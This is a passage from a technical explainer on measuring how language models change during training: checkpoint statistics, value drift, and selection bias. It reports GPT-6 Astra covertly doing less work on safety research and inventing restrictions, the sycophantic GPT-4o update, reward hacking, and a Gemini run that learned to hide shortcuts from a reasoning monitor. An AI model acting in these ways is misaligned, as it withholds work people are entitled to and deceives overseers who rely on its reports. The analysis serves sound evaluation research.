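Using the same test prompts at every checkpoint helps considerably. If each score has a standard error of $s$ and the errors at two checkpoints have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error of the change between them is

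$$s\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}.$$

Suppose $s$ is 2 percentage points. With new prompts each time, $\rho$ is zero and the change has a standard error of 2.8 points, so a 3-point drop could easily be noise. With the same prompts, $\rho$ might be 0.8, which would reduce the standard error to 1.3 points and make the same drop fairly clear. Beigi and colleagues got a similar benefit from using a fixed set of programs in their coding experiments.

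An average can also stay flat while two groups of examples move in opposite directions. Sorting examples by how the model handled them before training exposes this, as in the four-group experiment on preference pairs. But if researchers sort by randomly sampled answers, a group can appear to change when the model hasn't. Suppose a model refuses each of 100 prompts half the time. If researchers sample one answer to each, about 50 prompts will go into the "complied" group. If training changes nothing, the model will still refuse about 25 of those 50 at the next checkpoint, so refusals in this group will seem to rise from 0% to 50%. Researchers can avoid this by sorting the prompts with one set of answers and measuring the starting rate with another. Chen and colleagues didn't have this problem because they sorted pairs by log-probabilities, which are the same each time they are computed.

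The choice of horizontal axis can change the conclusion:

| Horizontal axis | Good for | Misleading when |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | Deciding when to stop one particular run | Runs differ in learning rate or batch size |
| KL divergence from the reference model | Comparing methods and policies | Much of the divergence is a change of style |
| Distance in weights | Comparing versions of one model | Large changes in the weights barely alter the answers |

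For example, if two runs both peak at a KL divergence of 20, one at step 100 and the other at step 300, the first looks more fragile on a chart of steps, even though both peak at the same point on a chart of KL divergence. KL divergence can also mislead, because a superficial change can raise it a lot. If a policy starts every answer with an opening that the reference model uses 1% of the time, and is otherwise unchanged, its KL divergence is $\log 100$, or 4.6. That is more than half of the KL divergence of 7.4 at which the gold score peaked in the earlier example.

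Repeated runs matter most when a behaviour appears suddenly. In the experiments by Wong and colleagues, six of ten runs on the easier data ended in hacking, so a researcher who had trained only one model would have had a 40% chance of seeing no hacking. It is better to plot the runs separately than to average them, because an average can make sudden changes look gradual. If ten runs each jump from no hacking to constant hacking at different steps between 100 and 200, their average rises gradually.

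Checkpoints also need to be close enough together to catch short-lived changes. OLMo's rise in "Yes" answers, described earlier, was clear at step 5 and gone by step 25. Since many changes come early, researchers should save more checkpoints at the start of a run than at the end.

A training trajectory alone doesn't establish a cause. To establish one, researchers need to continue training two copies of the same checkpoint, change one thing in the training of one copy, and compare the two.

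### Which stage of training changed the model?

Developers often want to know whether supervised fine-tuning or preference training gave a model a particular trait. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied this for opinions on contested subjects such as immigration and abortion. They selected 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, from a collection written by people in 75 countries. The model answered every question five times at each checkpoint, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%.

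Let $v_t(s)$ be the average probability of stance $s$ on a topic at checkpoint $t$. The drift magnitude is the change over a whole training stage:

$$M_s=v_{\text{end}}(s)-v_{\text{start}}(s)$$

The drift time is the fraction of the stage's steps that pass before $v_t(s)$ comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest value. A drift time of 0.1 means the stance came close to its most extreme value within the first tenth of the stage.

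The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models on either WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers. WildChat raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama's neutrality on immigration by 0.38, with a drift time of only 0.09. Alpaca raised neutrality by 0.01 and support by 0.15. These shifts match the training data, in which 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive.

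Bhatia and colleagues then continued with preference training, and concluded that it caused little or no drift on standard datasets. Their own figures for UltraFeedback are less clear-cut. Each cell below gives the changes in support, neutrality and opposition:

| Method | Abortion | Immigration | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | +0.05, −0.05, +0.01 | +0.11, −0.10, 0.00 | +0.20, −0.18, −0.01 |
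| DPO | +0.07, −0.13, +0.06 | +0.02, −0.12, +0.10 | +0.01, −0.10, +0.10 |
| SimPO | +0.11, −0.10, 0.00 | +0.18, −0.17, −0.01 | +0.27, −0.24, −0.03 |

Most of these changes are much smaller than the 0.38 from fine-tuning on WildChat, but 0.27 is not minimal. Neutrality also fell in all nine cases, which suggests a consistent effect rather than random fluctuation. The low drift times are weak evidence that the changes came early. If a stance hardly moves, the confidence interval around its extreme value covers most of the curve, so the drift time is low regardless of when the change occurred. For example, PPO's change in opposition to immigration was 0.00, yet its drift time was 0.42.

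The researchers suspected that standard preference pairs contain little information about opinions, because the preferred and rejected answers usually take similar positions and differ in length or tone. To test this, they had another model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They trained once with the supportive answers as preferred and once with the labels reversed.

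When the preference labels favoured supportive answers, DPO raised the Llama model's support for immigration by 0.53 and SimPO raised it by 0.15. When the labels were reversed, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition. PPO changed support by 0.00 under one labelling and −0.02 under the other. So preference training can change a model's stances if the answers in each pair differ in stance, but the result depends heavily on the method.

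The PPO result is odd, however, because PPO had raised support for immigration by 0.11 on UltraFeedback, a dataset not designed to do that. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's stability to its KL penalty, and weakening the penalty did allow larger changes. They also report that a *larger* $\beta$ let DPO move stances further, although at the optimum a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model. This is possibly because $\beta$ also multiplies DPO's gradient, so a run with a small $\beta$ may move the policy less in the same number of steps. Plotting stances against KL divergence would help separate the effect of the method from how far each run moved the policy.

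### Does fine-tuning matter more only because it comes first?

In *Value Drifts*, supervised fine-tuning always came before preference training, so it may have changed the models more only because base models have more to learn. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (Elcock, Shen and colleagues, July 2026) provides a partial check, because its four models had already been through both stages. The researchers trained them further on mathematics or programming, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO with an automatic checker. They measured 15 aspects of behaviour that the new training did not target, including refusals, truthfulness and flattery.

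To decide whether something had changed, they used an equivalence test. An ordinary significance test can miss a real change if there is too little data, so a negative result doesn't mean that nothing happened. An equivalence test counts a behaviour as unchanged only if the data rule out a shift of a chosen size, here five percentage points, in either direction. The results for the 60 combinations of model and behaviour were:

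| | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO with a checker |
|---|---|---|
| Average absolute change | 4.96 points | 1.53 points |
| Shifted | 18 | 3 |
| Equivalent to the starting model | 32 | 47 |
| Unclear | 10 | 10 |

Supervised fine-tuning changed the models more even when it came last, so its large effect in *Value Drifts* is probably not due only to the order of training. Using absolute values is important here because 28 of the measures rose after fine-tuning and 30 fell, and an average that let these changes cancel would have hidden most of the effect.

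Behaviours changed at different rates during training. When Qwen2.5-3B trained on mathematics, its score for following precise instructions had fallen by 7.39 points at the first checkpoint tested, more than 60% of the 11.83 points it had lost by the end. Elcock and colleagues doubt that stopping early would prevent this damage. Some other measures, including one of flattery, worsened early and then partly recovered. The model's internal representations kept moving away from their starting point during that recovery, so a score can recover without the model returning to its earlier state.

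Adding a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning reduced the drift. In two of the models, the average change on a more detailed set of measures fell from 4.68 points with no penalty to 2.29 with the strongest penalty, which reduced improvements as well as damage. Some of the difference between fine-tuning and GRPO may therefore come from how much each method changes the model. Even with the penalty, fine-tuning preserved behaviour less well than GRPO.

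A trait can also originate in one stage and become visible in another. In Countdown-Code, someone looking only at a chart of the hacking rate would have concluded that the change began in reinforcement learning. Tracing it to fine-tuning required a second run with clean fine-tuning data.

### Behaviour that nobody tracked

The sycophantic GPT-4o update shows that a model can do well on every recorded measure and still have an obvious fault. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version.

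The update had passed OpenAI's usual checks. Its scores on test sets looked good, and the small group of users who tried it beforehand seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were not specifically looking for sycophancy, and no test required for release measured it. OpenAI had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but had not made them part of the release process. OpenAI gave the positive user results more weight than the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

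The user trial was too close to the reward to serve as a withheld measure. One of the update's new training signals came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the trial also measured those ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage. If people tend to approve of answers that agree with them, this tendency will raise both the reward and the trial results. Measuring more checkpoints the same way would not have revealed the error.

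OpenAI also thinks that several changes, each of which looked beneficial alone, may have tipped the model into sycophancy when combined. A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer 1 point below a frank one, while user feedback scores it 1.5 points higher. If user feedback has weight $w$ and the main reward has weight $1-w$, the advantage of flattery is

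$$1.5w-(1-w)=2.5w-1,$$

which is positive once $w$ exceeds 0.4. Let $w$ start at 0.2, and suppose two proposed changes would each raise it by 0.15. Either change alone gives 0.35, and frank answers still score higher. Both together give 0.5, and flattery wins. Developers who test each change separately will find nothing wrong, so they need to repeat the full evaluation on the combined model.

After the incident, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and would block releases over behavioural problems even when the numbers looked good. Tests for known problems help only with those problems. Reading a sample of the model's ordinary answers at several checkpoints is slower and less precise, but it is more likely to reveal a problem nobody has thought to test for, and in this case the expert testers came closest to finding the sycophancy.

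### Picking the best checkpoint

Picking the best checkpoint also inflated the score in an experiment on generated training data, as it did for the win rates described earlier. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, looked for ordinary-looking data that changes how a model behaves on unrelated subjects, for example by making it recommend academic careers.

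In one method, a small model learned by reinforcement learning to write fine-tuning data that would favour a target behaviour. Its reward was an estimate of how much the data would do so, which took less compute than measuring the effect directly. Every ten steps, the researchers also ran a more direct test. They generated three datasets, fine-tuned a fresh model on each, and measured the behaviour. Over 100 steps, the estimate rose for all eight behaviours studied, but the direct score peaked between steps 20 and 50 for seven of them and at step 90 for the eighth. For the behaviour concerning academic careers, the direct score fell from a peak of 0.163 to 0.077.

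For each of eight behaviours, the researchers kept the checkpoint with the highest direct score and generated 256 new datasets from it. In all eight cases, the new datasets scored lower on average than the three used to choose the checkpoint.

We can estimate how large this bias would be if all the checkpoints were equally good. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the scores of datasets from one checkpoint. An average over three datasets has a standard error of $\tau/\sqrt3$, or $0.58\tau$. The highest of ten independent, normally distributed errors is about 1.54 standard errors above zero on average, so the winning score would be too high by

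$$1.54\times0.58\,\tau\approx0.89\,\tau.$$

Testing 12 datasets per checkpoint would halve the bias. The bias is also smaller when one checkpoint really is much better than the others, because luck then has less influence on which one is chosen.

The same bias can create the appearance of overoptimisation. Any noisy curve is lower after its highest point, so it means little that the score at step 100 was below the peak for every behaviour. If ten checkpoints were equally good, this would happen for all eight behaviours about 43% of the time. The timing of the peaks is better evidence of overoptimisation. If the checkpoints were equally good, at least seven of the eight peaks would fall between steps 20 and 50 less than 1% of the time, although this figure somewhat overstates the evidence because the range was chosen after seeing the results.

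Rescoring the selected models' answers with a better judge removes only part of the error. Ye and colleagues had a stronger model regrade the fine-tuned models' answers before adding a dataset to their collection. This can correct the first judge's mistakes, but it can't correct for a lucky training run because the answers are the same. When the researchers later retrained models on 540 datasets from an extended collection, only 66% of the datasets met the selection rule again, and most of those that failed had scored low originally. Researchers can test a chosen checkpoint by generating new answers from it, but they need to repeat the training to test the recipe.

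### When a change in training has several possible causes

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra sometimes did less work on safety research without telling the user. OpenAI knew when in training the behaviour developed but could not establish the cause.

The company built pairs of programming tasks with the same technical content, one presented as safety research and the other as research on making models more capable. As Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes the report, Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on the safety versions and 16% on the others. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. OpenAI then recalculated the gap after removing certain attempts. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, gives the results:

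| Attempts included | Gap |
|---|---|
| All | 6 points |
| Without open refusals | 5 points |
| Also without a stated decision to withhold help | 4.7 points |
| Also without any ethical doubt in the reasoning | 0.75 points |

Because the two versions of each task differed only in their description of the work, the description must have affected how much the finished model did. Instructions to be careful widened the gap by half, which fits OpenAI's suggestion that the model was overcautious. The last row of the table is also consistent with this, but is weaker evidence because attempts that contain ethical doubts may differ from the rest in other ways.

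The gap grew from almost zero to six points during reinforcement learning. OpenAI found one grader in that stage that, on certain tests, gave higher scores to quietly reduced effort than to an open refusal or a full attempt. It also found a fine-tuning dataset that made models more likely to invent restrictions and stop work on safety grounds. When OpenAI subtracted the weight changes associated with that dataset from the final model, the gap disappeared. But this edit is unusual, and it could have removed caution from several sources at once. IT之家 reports that further experiments did not show that the dataset alone explained the behaviour, and that OpenAI could not confirm that the grader was responsible.

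The growth during reinforcement learning could mean that the grader created the behaviour, or that reinforcement learning amplified a tendency from fine-tuning, as it did in Countdown-Code. A gap in percentage points can also widen just because a model gets better at everything. If a model goes from completing 1% of safety items and 1.6% of the others to completing 10% and 16%, the gap rises from 0.6 to 6 points, but the ratio stays the same. Researchers should therefore plot the ratio as well.

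Four training runs could separate the effects of the two suspected causes, the dataset and the grader: one run with both, one with only the dataset, one with only the grader, and one with neither. If the gap appeared only when both were present, removing either would fix it. Training a flagship model four times would be extremely expensive, so developers would probably have to use smaller models, which might not show the behaviour.

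### When a measure becomes part of training

A measure withheld from training loses its value once training optimises it, which happened by accident in one of Google's runs. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) report that a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

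The number of openly discussed shortcuts depends on how many shortcuts the model takes and on how often it mentions them:

$$\text{discussed}=\text{taken}\times\text{share mentioned}$$

Before the penalty, changes in the number discussed could reasonably indicate changes in the number taken, as long as the share mentioned stayed about the same. Under the penalty, the model could score better by reducing either the number taken or the share mentioned, so the 61% fall did not show how much the behaviour had improved. Dragan and Popa cite the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

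Penalising detected misbehaviour can still work, as it did in Countdown-Code. The researchers could tell the improvement was real because they could compute the true result of every puzzle separately from the reward. In Google's example, by contrast, the penalty applied to the model's account of its actions, which can change while the actions stay the same.

Repeatedly using a withheld measure to choose checkpoints or training recipes has a similar but usually weaker effect, because each choice favours models that happen to do well on that measure. Developers can guard against this by keeping a second measure, based on what the model does rather than what it writes about its actions, and using it only after they have made their choice.
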